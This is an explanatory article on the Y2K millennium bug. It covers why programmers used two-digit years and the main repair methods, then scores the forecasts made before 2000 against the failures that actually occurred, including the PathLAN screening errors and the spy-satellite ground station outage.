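# What the Y2K repair effort can and cannot show about heeding technology warnings

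## What was the year 2000 problem, and how was it repaired?

The year 2000 problem, also called Y2K or the millennium bug, was a fault in computer systems that stored the year as two digits, such as 99 for 1999. At the rollover from 1999 to 2000, these systems would record the year as 00, which they could not distinguish from 1900. During the 1990s, governments and firms carried out remediation, which meant finding systems with the fault, repairing or replacing them, and testing the results. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, put the worldwide cost at 300 to 500 billion dollars but acknowledged that the evidence for the figure is poor. Little of note then went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented serious damage or the danger was small to begin with, and they cite the case when experts warn of other hazards, including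 climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

### Why programmers dropped the century

Business computers of the 1960s read much of their data from 80-column punched cards, and memory was expensive. A programmer who wrote 1 July 1967 as 670701 instead of 19670701 saved two characters per date, and lost nothing as long as all the dates fell in one century. Alan Greenspan, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, wrote programs like this in the 1960s and 1970s and was proud of the space he saved. The idea that the programs might last more than a few years "never entered our minds", he reportedly told Congress in 1998. Programmers kept using two-digit years after storage became cheap, partly because new programs had to work with files that older ones had written.

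Published standards then gave the two-digit year official standing. The US government's *Calendar Date* (1968), which covered data that federal agencies exchanged, prescribed a six-digit date. It allowed a four-digit year where the data spanned more than one century, as the historian Zachary Loeb notes in *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026). The computer industry's draft standard, American National Standards Committee X3's *Representation for Calendar Date for Machine-to-Machine Data Interchange*, appeared for public comment in January 1970. It also made two digits the rule and allowed four "in certain applications". The final 1971 standard instead made four digits the norm and two an option. In *What's the Date?* (1971), a note on the new standard in Honeywell Computer Journal, the computer scientist Robert Bemer advised "extreme caution" with the short forms.

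So the committees knew that the short form had a limit, but they left the choice to individual programmers, who had good reason to save space. The revised standard that the National Bureau of Standards adopted for federal use in 1988, *Representation for Calendar Date and Ordinal Date for Information Interchange*, still allowed the short form. NIST's *Representation of Calendar Date for Information Interchange* (1998) was written with the rollover in mind, but it reached federal agencies less than fourteen months before January 1, 2000.

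### What a two-digit year does to a calculation

In 1999, a program that stored years as two digits would correctly calculate the age of a person born in 1950 as 99 − 50 = 49. In 2000, it would calculate 00 − 50 = −50, while a program with four-digit years would calculate 2000 − 1950 = 50.

A negative age is at least conspicuous. IBM's *The Year 2000 and 2-Digit Dates* (1998), a planning guide for the company's customers, describes a worse case. Many programs have no use for a minus sign in an age and ignore it. Someone born in 1961 turns 39 in 2000; the faulty sum gives −61, and the program records 61, a believable age that no clerk would query. (For the person born in 1950 the missing sign happens to turn −50 into the right answer, which shows how little a single test case can prove.)

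Sorting by date also goes wrong, because 00 comes before 99 and the newest records end up among the oldest. A credit card that expires in 00 appears to have expired in 1900. Some programmers had also used certain years as codes, such as 99 for "never expires" or 00 for a record that the program should skip.

The effect of a bad date depended on the system. Some systems kept working normally because nothing important depended on the date. Others treated the wrong figure as correct, stored it and passed it to other programs, so the error spread unnoticed. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, Minnesota, aged 104, was invited to join a class for four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as 88, and 92 − 88 is 4. Still other systems stopped because the calculation produced a value the program had no instructions for. Thomas cites an aluminium plant whose control software subtracted the number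 of the day from 366 and could only handle a positive result. On 31 December 1996, day 366 of a leap year, the result was zero. The system shut down at once, and plant equipment was damaged.

Loeb calls it "next to impossible" to predict which of these would happen to a particular system. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997), a guide for federal agencies, the General Accounting Office, which audits for the US Congress, warned that the system paying disabled veterans might halt, or might print cheques so wrong that staff would have to shut it down. It could not say which. The outcome depended on details scattered through millions of lines of code: whether a field kept its minus sign, whether a programmer had added a check for impossible values, which other programs read the same file. Often nobody had recorded these details. Thomas spoke to the 60 departmental IT directors of a large British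 group and found that none was confident they could rebuild the key systems without introducing errors, typically because former staff had made undocumented changes to private copies of the software. To find out what a system would do, somebody had to read its code or run it with the clock set forward.

### Three kinds of machine

Most of the trouble was in business software on large computers, such as payroll, billing, insurance and pension systems. Owners could usually edit these programs if the source code (the text programmers write, as opposed to the version the machine runs) still existed. IBM stressed that each correction was easy by itself. The work was difficult because there were so many corrections and because programs shared files, so changing the format of one file could break every other program that read it.

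Personal computers also had a fault in their built-in clocks. A battery-powered chip kept the time while the machine was off, but it advanced only the last two digits of the year; the century was stored in a separate memory location that normally held 19. The effect at the rollover depended on the BIOS, the built-in program that starts the computer and reads the chip. Many later versions handled the change correctly. On quite a lot of machines, however, the operating system received a year it treated as invalid and reset the date to 1980. New files then carried false dates and could be left out of later processing. Many of these machines could be fixed by setting the date by hand once. But one BIOS from 1994–95 forced any date after 1999 back to 1994, and no software could override it, so the owner had to replace the BIOS or the whole computer.

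An embedded system is a small computer built into other equipment, such as a lift, a pump or a medical device. Lifts, for instance, keep dates for maintenance and alarms. Owners of such equipment might not know that it contained a clock. They generally could not edit the software, which belonged to the manufacturer and often had no documentation, so they had to ask the manufacturer, test the equipment or replace it. Experts quoted in the OECD's *The Year 2000* (1998) expected only 1 to 3 per cent of these devices to fail, but they also thought there might be 25 billion chips in service, which would mean 250 to 750 million faulty ones.

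All three kinds of machine could also get the leap year wrong. A year divisible by 4 is a leap year, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Programmers who knew the whole rule got 2000 right, and those who knew only the first part got it right by luck. Those who knew the exception for 100 but not the one for 400 left out 29 February 2000, and their programs would run a day ahead from then on, with every weekday wrong. A system that took 00 for 1900 would make the same mistake, because 1900 was not a leap year. Thomas, whose teams checked many personal computers, never found one with this fault.

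### How a repair project ran

The GAO guide sets out the steps that most large organisations followed in some form. The first was an inventory of every system, including telephone exchanges and building equipment that the computer department had never looked after. The inventory alone could be a large job. One oil company had more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms.

Assessment came next. GAO assumed agencies would lack the time and staff to repair everything, so managers had to sort their systems into those they must fix, those they should fix and those that could wait. They ranked the systems by how much harm a failure would do and when it would first occur. For a program handling five-year loans, that date came well before 2000.

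Programmers then made the repairs. They could not convert everything at once, so they wrote bridge programs, which translated dates between the old and new formats as data passed between systems. This let repaired and unrepaired software run side by side.

Testing took the longest. GAO expected it to need more than a year and over half the budget. Staff tested each program alone, then groups of related programs, then the whole system, and finally the system with real operating data. They often needed a separate set of machines, because moving the clock forward on a live system could corrupt its records. Many contracts defined success by four rules that the British standards body BSI published in January 1997. In substance, the rules required that no date interrupt operation, that calculations give consistent results before, during and after 2000, that the century always be stated or follow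 from an unambiguous rule, and that 2000 count as a leap year.

The last step was to write a contingency plan. GAO estimated that formal testing catches 80 to 90 per cent of software errors, with the rest appearing in use. A repaired system could also receive bad data, or none, from a supplier that had not fixed its own systems. Agencies therefore prepared manual procedures for their essential work. In a separate guide, GAO told them to work out how each failure would affect their operations before writing the plan, and to test the plan afterwards.

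### Four ways to repair a date

In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem listed ten repair approaches, most of them variants of four.

**Four-digit expansion** meant rewriting years such as 50 as 1950 in every file and changing every program to match. IBM called it the only complete, long-term solution because it removed the ambiguity about the century. It was also slow and expensive. Records grew longer, neighbouring fields had to move, and every organisation that exchanged the data had to change at the same time or build a bridge to convert between formats. *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, an article for programmers, rated it the riskiest choice for anyone starting late because it was easy to overlook a file or a connection.

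**Windowing** left the data unchanged. Programmers added a rule that assigned the century by a cut-off, or pivot, year. With a pivot of 50, the program reads 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999 and 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049, so it correctly calculates the age of our person born in 1950 as 50. The method was cheaper and simpler to test, and organisations could apply it program by program. But a window covers only 100 years, so it cannot serve a register that includes both infants and centenarians. Connected programs must also use the same window, and even one company's products did not always do so. According to Microsoft, Outlook put birthdays in a window from 95 years back to five years ahead, while two versions of Word read 00 as 2000 and every other two-digit year as 19-something. A birth year of 03 entered in 1999 would be 2003 in Outlook and 1903 in those versions of Word.

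A fixed window also runs out, unlike a sliding window, which moves forward each year but still covers only a century. Reports in January 2020 suggested that fixed windows had begun to run out. Clare O'Gara (2020), on the security site SecureWorld, relayed a *New Scientist* estimate that 80 per cent of the computers fixed in 1999 had used windowing, with 00 to 20 treated as the 2000s. Thousands of Polish cash registers could not print receipts, according to *The Pull of the Present* (2020), which cites the same magazine. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020) adds that a wrestling video game stopped working at midnight. It also reports that the maker of Splunk, a program for analysing computer logs, found the fault in November 2019 and sent out a correction the same week.

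The link to the 1999 repairs is weaker than the headlines implied. Neither the game nor Splunk existed in 1999, so their programmers could at most have copied the old convention. Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020) reported that New York's parking meters, the best-known case, refused cards because the operator had not updated an anti-fraud setting. Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all?* (2020) cautioned that this might have been an ordinary lapse with a different cause. The cash registers are the most likely example of an expired window, but the report on them mentions only a clock glitch. More failures may come because programmers chose different pivot years. Windows that start at 1930 end with 2029, and those that start at 1950 end with 2049. Thomas says nobody knows how many are still in use.

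**Replacement** meant buying or writing a new system. It removed the old code along with the fault, and it was often the only choice for a computer or controller that nobody could edit. But it was hard to finish before the deadline. Thomas reports that most companies could not resist adding new features, so their projects overran and they cut testing short. This led to failures that rarely appeared in public as Y2K failures. Some suppliers also pressed customers to replace equipment that had never contained a clock.

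**Clock rollback** set a computer's clock to an earlier year so that it would not reach 2000. The usual shift was 28 years, because weekdays and leap years repeat together over that period. For example, 1 January fell on a Saturday in both 1972 and 2000, and both years had a 29 February. ESJ's *Windowing as a Y2K solution* (1999) describes a software version called encapsulation, which also shifts the stored dates, then shifts them back for screens and reports. The birth year 1950 becomes 22, the current year becomes 72, and 72 − 22 gives the correct age of 50 without any change to the program's logic. The method was quick, and simple rollback could work on a device whose software nobody could read. But it also fails outside a limited span. Someone born in 1920 becomes 92, giving an age of 72 − 92 = −20. A machine set back to 1972 also exchanges dates with the outside world that are 28 years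 wrong unless something translates them, and its clock reaches 2000 in 2028.

### A short timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1960s | Programmers leave out the century to save space on cards and in memory |
| November 1968 | The US government publishes its six-digit date standard |
| 1971 | The American national standard permits two-digit years; Bemer advises caution |
| Late 1980s to early 1990s | Systems that handle dates beyond 1999 begin to fail |
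| 1996 | The US House of Representatives holds its first hearing on the problem |
| January 1997 | BSI publishes its four rules |
| September 1997 | GAO issues its guide; half of 24 major federal departments and agencies have yet to finish assessment |
| December 1998 | The date by which most companies had aimed to finish, leaving 1999 as a margin |
| February 1999 | The International Y2K Cooperation Center opens to coordinate national efforts |
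| 1 January 2000 | Rollover: scattered failures, most of them minor |
| 29 February to 1 March 2000 | The leap day passes, and with it the other date that programmers had to check |

There have since been two competing views of Y2K. Thomas considers it a near miss. He holds that the fault was real and widespread, and that it took a great deal of money and labour to remove most of it in time. He led Deloitte & Touche's international year 2000 services, so he had a stake in the work, but he also grants that suppliers, consultants and headline writers somewhat exaggerated the threat. The opposing view, which Thomas describes as widespread, is that the bug was a myth that consultants invented to make money. A more moderate version accepts that the fault existed but holds that most of the spending was unnecessary, because the failures would have been few and easy to fix. The quiet January fits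 either view, so the evidence has to come from the forecasts, the tests, the faults that slipped through, the spending, and the countries that did less.

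## What did the warnings say, and how accurate were they?

There was never a single Y2K warning. The forecasts made six separate claims, each bolder than the one before:

1. Date faults were common in computer systems.
2. Business systems would fail if nobody repaired them.
3. Faulty embedded systems would interrupt power, water and other basic services.
4. Failures would cascade from one organisation to the next.
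5. A recession would follow.
6. Society would collapse.

Different people made these claims at different times, and anyone could accept the first two while thinking the last one absurd.

### Twenty-five years of small warnings

Robert Bemer gave the earliest and mildest warnings, and he had already supplied a remedy. In the late 1950s, when a group of Mormons wanted to put their genealogical records on a computer, Bemer gave the programming language COBOL a feature that allowed four-digit years, according to Time's *The History And The Hype* (January 1999). Programmers ignored it. IBM kept two-digit years in its System/360 computers, which set the industry's habits in the 1960s.

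Bemer did not always argue against two-digit years. In July 1970, as an engineer at General Electric, he drafted a directive on converting company files to six-digit dates, citing the draft from American National Standards Committee X3 in support. He wanted the year to come before the month and day, which makes files easier to sort, but he did not object to dropping the century. His 1971 warning in the Honeywell Computer Journal was one sentence in an endnote, and it did not mention 2000. He named the year in a 1979 article in Interface Age, where he wrote that a program without the century digits "may fail from ambiguity in the year 2000", as Loeb quotes him. Time reports that both articles met with derision.

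Other people noticed the fault but could not get it fixed. The computer scientist Ross Anderson was in charge of communications security at a bank in 1986, when it was rebuilding its branch accounts on an American software package. His boss noticed the two-digit dates and worked out that 180-day deposits would break first, 180 days before the rollover, followed by 90-day deposits and finally current accounts. According to *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), senior managers answered that the board had approved the strategy and that they would tolerate no opposition. The boss resigned in February 1987. The bank later spent a great deal of money on repairs, because it had altered the package so heavily that it could not install the corrected version.

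In January 1985 a programmer on Usenet, an early network of online forums, guessed in the thread *Computer bugs in the year 2000* that IBM would start moving around 1995. It was a good guess, as Time reports that Congress, the White House and the press caught on from 1995 onward. By then Peter de Jager, a Canadian whose manager at IBM had laughed at the same worry in 1977, was giving more than 85 lectures a year. He made a much bigger claim than Bemer's, that the "economy worldwide would stop" and people would have no water or power. "Would" suggests a condition, perhaps that nobody made repairs, but none appears in the quotation, which Time printed with gaps.

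### Faults were common, and most did little harm

The claim that date faults were common proved right before the rollover. Cap Gemini, a technology consulting firm, asked large US companies whether they had already had a date failure. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that 7 per cent of 128 companies said yes in December 1997, and that the figure was 37 per cent by March 1998. By September 1999 it was 75 per cent, according to ESJ's *The Y2K Bug Has Already Struck En Masse* (1999). Only 2 per cent reported a disruption to business. Those companies were repairing their systems, so the 2 per cent shows how well staff coped with faults that slipped through, but is weak evidence of what would have happened at a company that had done nothing.

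The sceptical AVweb article *Why the Millennium Bug Won't Bite* treated the early failures as a reason for calm. It pointed out that financial systems had handled dates after 1999 since the 1970s, because 30-year bonds issued then matured in the 2000s. The writer had worked on software for Visa between 1993 and 1995, when Y2K compliance was already "the law of the land" there. The point about bonds is fair, but Visa is a weaker example, since the company later found that about a tenth of card terminals could not handle cards expiring in 2000.

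Official forecasts for unrepaired business systems were less dramatic than the headlines. In February 1999 the Senate committee estimated that recovering from the failure of a critical system would cost between $20,000 and $3.5 million, and that restoring the lost functions would take an average of 3 to 15 days. A small firm might get through such an outage on paper records.

In April 1999 Lou Marcoccio, an analyst at the technology research firm Gartner Group, expected only about 10 per cent of failures to come in the two weeks after 1 January, according to Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999). A month later his colleague Chris Morris forecast 25 per cent before the rollover, 8 per cent within two weeks of it and 55 per cent at some time during 2000, according to Computerworld's *Y2K failures to increase soon, says Gartner* (1999). By the autumn Marcoccio expected 25 per cent in the last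 quarter of 1999, according to Computerworld's *y2k effects last throughout 2000* (1999). Gartner had good reason to expect the failures to be spread out, because many programs would first handle a date beyond 1999 well before or after 1 January.

The Cap Gemini surveys support the part of Gartner's forecast about early failures. Nobody can check the rest, because nobody counted the failures. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, noted that companies and countries had no incentive to report their problems. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, told the International Y2K Cooperation Center that they had no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. The forecast was useful because it made a quiet New Year's Day unsurprising, but without a count of failures it was very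 hard to prove wrong.

### How many embedded systems were faulty?

The warnings about power and water rested largely on the share of embedded systems that would fail, and estimates of that share differed enormously.

| Estimate | Unit | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Experts quoted by the OECD, 1998 | Chips | 1–3% |
| British government report, on 1997 research | Embedded systems | about 5% |
| Same report, manufacturing sites | Embedded systems | about 15% |
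| Same report, more sophisticated equipment | Embedded systems | 50–80% |
| Kraft, by March 1999 | Factory controllers | about 0.4% |
| Senate committee, late 1998 and early 1999 | Chips | 2–3% |
| Senate committee, last quarter of 1999 | Chips | 0.001% |

A test by the food company Kraft, which Thomas describes, shows how such figures depend on which devices are counted. Kraft tested 832 programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. About 10 per cent of them, or 83, used dates, and about three of those had a fault. The fault rate was therefore 4 per cent among controllers that used dates, close to the British figure, but roughly 0.4 per cent among all the controllers tested.

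The fault rate also depends on whether chips or whole machines are counted. If 2 per cent of chips are faulty and the faults are independent, a machine with 35 chips has about an even chance of containing at least one faulty chip. A rate of 50 per cent or more for complicated equipment is therefore compatible with a low rate for chips. A device can also fail a compliance test and still do its job. At Cambridge, Anderson came across a 24-hour heart recorder that would stamp the wrong date on its tape. Doctors used the written report and not the tape, so the date did not matter.

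None of this explains the fall in the Senate committee's figure, since both numbers refer to chips. The earlier one was a projection, and the later one came from an analysis of tests. If 25 billion chips were in service, as the OECD's experts thought possible, the estimated number of faulty ones fell from between 500 and 750 million to 250,000. The committee did not identify the tests or the devices, and its final figure of 0.001 per cent is about 400 times lower than Kraft's, so the exact figure deserves little trust. The downward revision is easier to believe, because Kraft's engineers and Cambridge's departments both examined real equipment and found few serious faults.

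There was still reason to test controllers even though few were faulty. The International Y2K Cooperation Center warned in 1999 that affected controllers tended to fail completely, and that a backup of the same design would fail along with the original. Kraft could not sell food if it was unsure whether the line had cooked it properly, and it had to check all 832 of its controllers to find the three faulty ones.

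### Blackouts and cascades

The US Senate committee's February 1999 report was the most careful official forecast, though its chairman and vice-chairman wrote in its opening that they could not predict what would happen because "the data simply does not exist." The committee still assessed the economy sector by sector. It thought a prolonged nationwide blackout unlikely but local and regional power cuts a distinct possibility, and it worried most about some 1,000 small rural utilities. It expected telephones and cash machines to work. It did not expect planes to fall out of the sky, but thought flights and trade with some countries might suffer. It was more pessimistic about health care, where over 90 per cent of doctors' offices had yet to address the problem, and about emergency telephone lines run by local governments. It had no data pointing to national social or economic collapse, and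 it expected worse problems abroad than at home.

These forecasts were largely accurate for the United States, but the committee hedged them so heavily that few outcomes short of catastrophe would have proved them wrong.

Predictions of cascading failure had less evidence to support them. Anderson told a Cambridge seminar in July 1998 that the greatest risk lay in supply chains that were very long, as in energy, or very broad, as in aviation. He took the aviation example from Thomas, who had pointed out that European air traffic depended on more than two hundred systems besides air traffic control, from fuel pipelines to baggage handling. Anderson also knew of contrary evidence. For years, sellers of backup computer sites had sponsored papers concluding that an average firm could not survive long without its computers. But when an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London wiped out the systems of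 hundreds of firms in the early 1990s, reportedly none went out of business.

Thomas gives two reasons why the predicted cascade of failures did not happen. The largest companies had repaired their systems and the connections between them, which is to the credit of the repair effort. The systems also turned out to depend on each other less tightly than people had feared, so the forecast was too high from the start.

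### Yardeni's recession

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's securities business in New York, estimated a 30 per cent chance of a severe global recession when he began studying Y2K in the summer of 1997. Within a year he had doubled his estimate to 60 per cent, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. By early July 1998 he had raised it to 70 per cent, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998).

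He expected banks to start checking during 1999 which borrowers had unrepaired computers and to cut off their credit, so the slump could begin before any computer failed. US output might fall by 5 per cent over one to two years, compared with 3.7 per cent in the oil shock of 1973–74. But he said, "I'm not predicting the end of life on planet Earth."

In mid-December 1999 the economist Ed Yardeni was still forecasting a steep drop in growth for the first half of 2000. On 3 January 2000 he said that if the next few days went smoothly, "I'll say I was wrong", according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* (2005).

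A single miss does not show that Yardeni's 70 per cent forecast was unreasonable, since events with a 70 per cent chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so lower scores are better. Yardeni's 70 per cent scores 0.49, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. His original 30 per cent was by far his best forecast, scoring 0.09. He raised it because he thought repairs were falling behind schedule, and he kept a bleak forecast through 1999, when the repairs caught up.

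### Ranking the countries

Several organisations also ranked countries by risk. In late November 1999 a British consultancy, International Monitoring, sorted most of the world into bands by preparedness. The Los Angeles Times printed the full list in *Company Rates Countries on Their Level of Preparedness for Year 2000 Complications*. The best-prepared band had 14 members, including the United States, Britain, Chile and Bermuda. The least-prepared band had 12, including Egypt, Bangladesh and Qatar. The firm had too little information to judge another 33.

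The rankings disagreed. International Monitoring had inadequate information on Iceland, while Gartner listed it that autumn among the countries with the highest compliance. Costa Rica was in Gartner's top group but two bands lower on International Monitoring's list. In March 1999 Australia's foreign ministry placed Germany and Japan among the countries at high or extreme risk, and eight months later International Monitoring put both in its second-best band. Repairs made during 1999 explain some of that gap, but much of it came from guesswork.

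These lists used countries' preparation to predict harm, and the prediction failed. Most of the badly ranked countries, including Russia, had little disruption. A computer fault can do little damage to a power grid that people run by hand, and the Senate committee admitted it was somewhat surprised, partly because people knew so little about how automated other countries' power and telephone systems were.

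### The sceptics

Anderson is the most useful sceptic because he started out worried and changed his mind after looking at machines. In 1996 he bought a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, partly in case the bug caused unrest. At the July 1998 seminar he gave a 5 per cent chance of serious national disruption, 15 per cent of lesser but significant disruption, 60 per cent of indirect harm from business failures abroad, and 20 per cent of no measurable damage to the economy. He said these estimates were rough and typical of opinion among engineers working on Y2K. They add up to 100 per cent, so they can be read as one forecast, in which the last outcome, the one that happened, had only a one-in-five chance.

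The university then surveyed its own systems across more than a hundred departments and about thirty colleges, which ran laboratories, treated hospital patients and operated what were in effect hotels. Each listed its systems, marked the critical ones, and tested them or wrote to the supplier. Most were fine, and most of the faulty ones only needed their date reset after New Year. Manufacturers had already supplied corrections for all the affected major equipment, such as the university's NMR scanners. A small group had to be replaced, including several radiation counters, two door-entry systems and three burglar alarms. Anderson judged that none of these would have caused a catastrophe if nobody had noticed the fault before January. If an electronic door fails, for example, a locksmith can fit a metal lock in half an hour.

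Anderson concluded that most of the effort had been wasted and that the average small business owner who did nothing "appears to be acting quite rationally". For small organisations, the survey supports him. If anything, it overstates the problem, because departments used it to ask for new equipment, in one case a microwave oven for the staffroom. But Cambridge could have ignored the problem with little harm because its suppliers had corrected their products. The survey did not cover power companies or large banks, which still worried Anderson. Three weeks before the rollover, he thought a household name might collapse, that air travel might be mildly chaotic for months, and that industrial accidents were likely in less strictly regulated countries. These forecasts also proved too pessimistic.

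He wrote that journalists had given his 1997 and 1998 warnings huge coverage but found his reassurance boring. By then his well had broken, and he was not sure he could be bothered to fix it.

The Australian Treasury's forecast came closest to the outcome. In March 1999 the foreign ministry told the cabinet that up to half of the world's governments and companies might suffer at least one critical system failure, at a total cost of up to 3.2 trillion dollars. Treasury called this "overly pessimistic", according to cabinet papers that The Canberra Times reported on after their release. It expected a small economic effect and was puzzled that Germany and Japan were rated as high risks. It argued that firms knew exactly when the trouble would come and had time to plan ways to keep producing while they fixed it. Treasury admitted that the impact was hard to predict and did not claim that the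 bug was harmless. The economist John Quiggin went much further in 2005, attributing the whole response of English-speaking countries to "gross overestimates".

### Revisions and scores

Several forecasters lowered their estimates of disruption before the rollover. In October 1998 Edward Kelley, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, was cautiously optimistic that enough work had been done to prevent major disruption in the United States. By autumn 1999 Gartner expected isolated technical failures in most regions, most of which would be fixed promptly. Concern shifted from technical failures to how the public would react. Gartner found that 55 per cent of the 14,000 people it surveyed in 21 countries planned to withdraw two to six weeks' worth of cash. Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of confidence, and Anderson came to see public panic as Britain's main direct risk.

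Governments did not scale back their preparations as the forecasts became less severe. The US government had expected to spend more than 7.5 billion dollars and spent about 8.5 billion, and its emergency agency had some 800 staff on duty for the rollover. Australia spent 544 million Australian dollars in all. The US had a decent excuse, because the low figure for faulty chips arrived in the last quarter of 1999, when most of the money had been spent. The Senate committee defended the spending on the evidence it had in 1998 and early 1999, which indicated that 2 to 3 per cent of chips would fail.

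The scores below compare each claim with what happened after the repairs. They cannot settle how much harm unrepaired systems would have done.

| Claim | Who made it | Revised before the rollover? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date faults were common | Bemer, 1979; Cap Gemini's surveys, 1997–99 | No need: reports of failures kept rising | Right |
| Business systems would fail if left alone | Senate committee, 1999; Australia's foreign ministry, 1999 | Little | Right that many would fail; the harm is still in dispute |
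| Embedded systems would stop power and water | De Jager, for whole economies; Senate committee, for local power cuts | Yes, with the fault rate falling from 2–3% to 0.001% | Wrong on scale |
| Failures would cascade | Anderson, 1998 | Largely, by late 1999 | Wrong |
| A recession would follow | Yardeni, 1997–99 | Upwards, from 30% to 70% | Wrong |
| Society would collapse | Survivalists; de Jager came close, as Time quoted him | The Senate committee had no data to support it in February 1999 | Wrong |

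## What failed, and what would have failed without repairs?

The quiet rollover is weak evidence about how much harm unrepaired systems would have done, because it is consistent with both a small danger and a large one that the repairs removed. Successful prevention can therefore look like a false alarm, a problem known as the prevention paradox. Uenuma (2019), in *20 Years Later, the Y2K bug seems like a joke*, argued that the bug became a punch line because people behind the scenes had taken it seriously. After Nevada had paid for repairs, its budget director said in The Record-Courier's *State reports virtually no Y2K related glitches*, "We'll never know if we spent too much money on it."

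A quiet rollover should do little to change anyone's mind about whether the danger was real. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the danger was real and that it was exaggerated. Suppose also that the chance of a quiet rollover was 90 per cent if the danger was real and programmers had repaired most systems, and 99 per cent if the danger was exaggerated. In 200 possible worlds, 100 of each kind, the rollover would be quiet in 90 of the first kind and 99 of the second. The danger was real in 90 of those 189 quiet worlds, so after a quiet rollover this person should put the chance that it was real at about 48 per cent, down from 50.

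The percentages are invented, but the answer is not very sensitive to them. Lowering the 90 to 70 gives 41 per cent. The answer changes a great deal only if nobody made any repairs. In that case, a real danger might leave only a 5 per cent chance of a quiet day, so a quiet day should lower the same person's belief in the danger from 50 per cent to about 5. The paradox does not support the alarmists either, since anyone can credit a quiet day to precautions, even against a danger that never existed.

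Better evidence has to come from systems that somebody tested with dates in 2000 or that nobody repaired, and no one collected it properly. Slate reported in 2009 that the Senate committee's final report had avoided looking deeply into whether the money was well spent, and that no other government, private or academic body had studied the question since. A House subcommittee called the federal spending justified without investigating whether agencies had wasted any. Its chairman, Stephen Horn, pointed out that listed companies had spent heavily too and argued that their boards would not have permitted waste, according to Computerworld's *Congress fed Y2K spending justified*. The remaining evidence is a mixture of incident lists, news reports and recollections, some of them unreliable.

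### Failures before the rollover

Many programs had to process dates in 2000 before that year began, which is why three-quarters of the large US companies in Cap Gemini's survey had already had a date failure by September 1999. Thomas collected British examples. In the late 1980s, Marks & Spencer reportedly rejected a delivery of tinned meat because its stock system read an expiry date in 2000 as 1900 and treated the meat as nearly 90 years old. An insurer sent out renewal notices for cover that ran from 1996 to 1900.

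The most disruptive British failure came on Wednesday 29 December 1999, when card terminals made by Racal and supplied by the bank HSBC rejected valid cards at thousands of retailers. The terminals looked four working days ahead when they processed a sale, so they were already handling dates in 2000. Retailers put their lost sales at 5 million dollars and reportedly threatened to sue. The faulty terminals were among the bank's new ones, so recent equipment was not necessarily safe.

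The aluminium plant that stopped on 31 December 1996 is often cited as an example of a date fault in heavy industry, but some details are uncertain. The account that Thomas quotes from the International Y2K Cooperation Center places the plant first in Western Australia and a few lines later in New Zealand. The rest of the story fits New Zealand, where midnight comes before it does in Tasmania and Western Australia comes last. Operators at a sister plant in Tasmania, which ran the same software, heard about the shutdown in time to override the program by hand. The case shows that a date error could stop a factory, but the error came from counting the days of a leap year, and a check that looked only for two-digit years would have missed it.

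According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *First Y2K Doomsday Passes With Whimper Instead of Bang* (1999), 46 US states began their 2000 fiscal year on 1 July 1999, so their budget programs had to handle dates in 2000 six months before the rollover. The only reported fault was in Nebraska, where technicians upgrading a database of warrants for minor offences erased about 2,500 of them and then recovered them from backups. The states had been repairing their systems, so this result, like the rollover itself, doesn't show what would have failed without repairs. It should still have made a quiet January less surprising.

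### Failures at the rollover and after it

The failure that did the most harm to people was in PathLAN, a computer system that nine English hospitals used in screening pregnant women for Down's syndrome. It had worked without trouble for ten years, but from January 2000 it got the women's dates of birth wrong. The chance of Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age, so the error distorted the estimate of risk. More than 150 women received wrong results, and women who belonged in the high-risk group were told they needed no further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition.

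The most serious failure on the night itself was in US military intelligence. *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (Myers, 2000) reported the next day that a computer at a ground station of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had failed at midnight Greenwich time. The station lost contact with a satellite for two to three hours, although the satellite kept working. Very little data came through from five satellites for several days afterwards, according to Thomas. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, said in Aviation Week's *Information lost after satellite system Y2K failure, Pentagon says* that some data "is lost forever" but called the loss minor. The Chicago Tribune wrote of a possible vast loss of information. The Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, answered that "the story was wrong" (Department of Defense, *DoD News Briefing*,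 2000), and outsiders cannot check either account.

The repair itself had broken the ground station. In Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*, Bacon explained that staff had tested each section of the fix but never all of them together, and the sections did not fit together. A full test would have required shutting down a critical computer. Bacon called the failure the only significant breakdown among several thousand Pentagon systems, on which the department had spent $3.6 billion.

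Other repairs also went wrong. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant as Y2K fixes filled utility bills with unrelated data, and 20,000 customers got correct bills a month late. The telephone company in Milwaukee updated its software and introduced so many errors into the directory's government listings that it agreed to reprint them. Thomas describes an Australian utility whose hasty replacement system could no longer issue accurate bills or collect direct debits. The utility ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it. Thomas was an expert witness in the court case that followed. The repair effort caused these failures, so they are not evidence of what unrepaired systems would have done.

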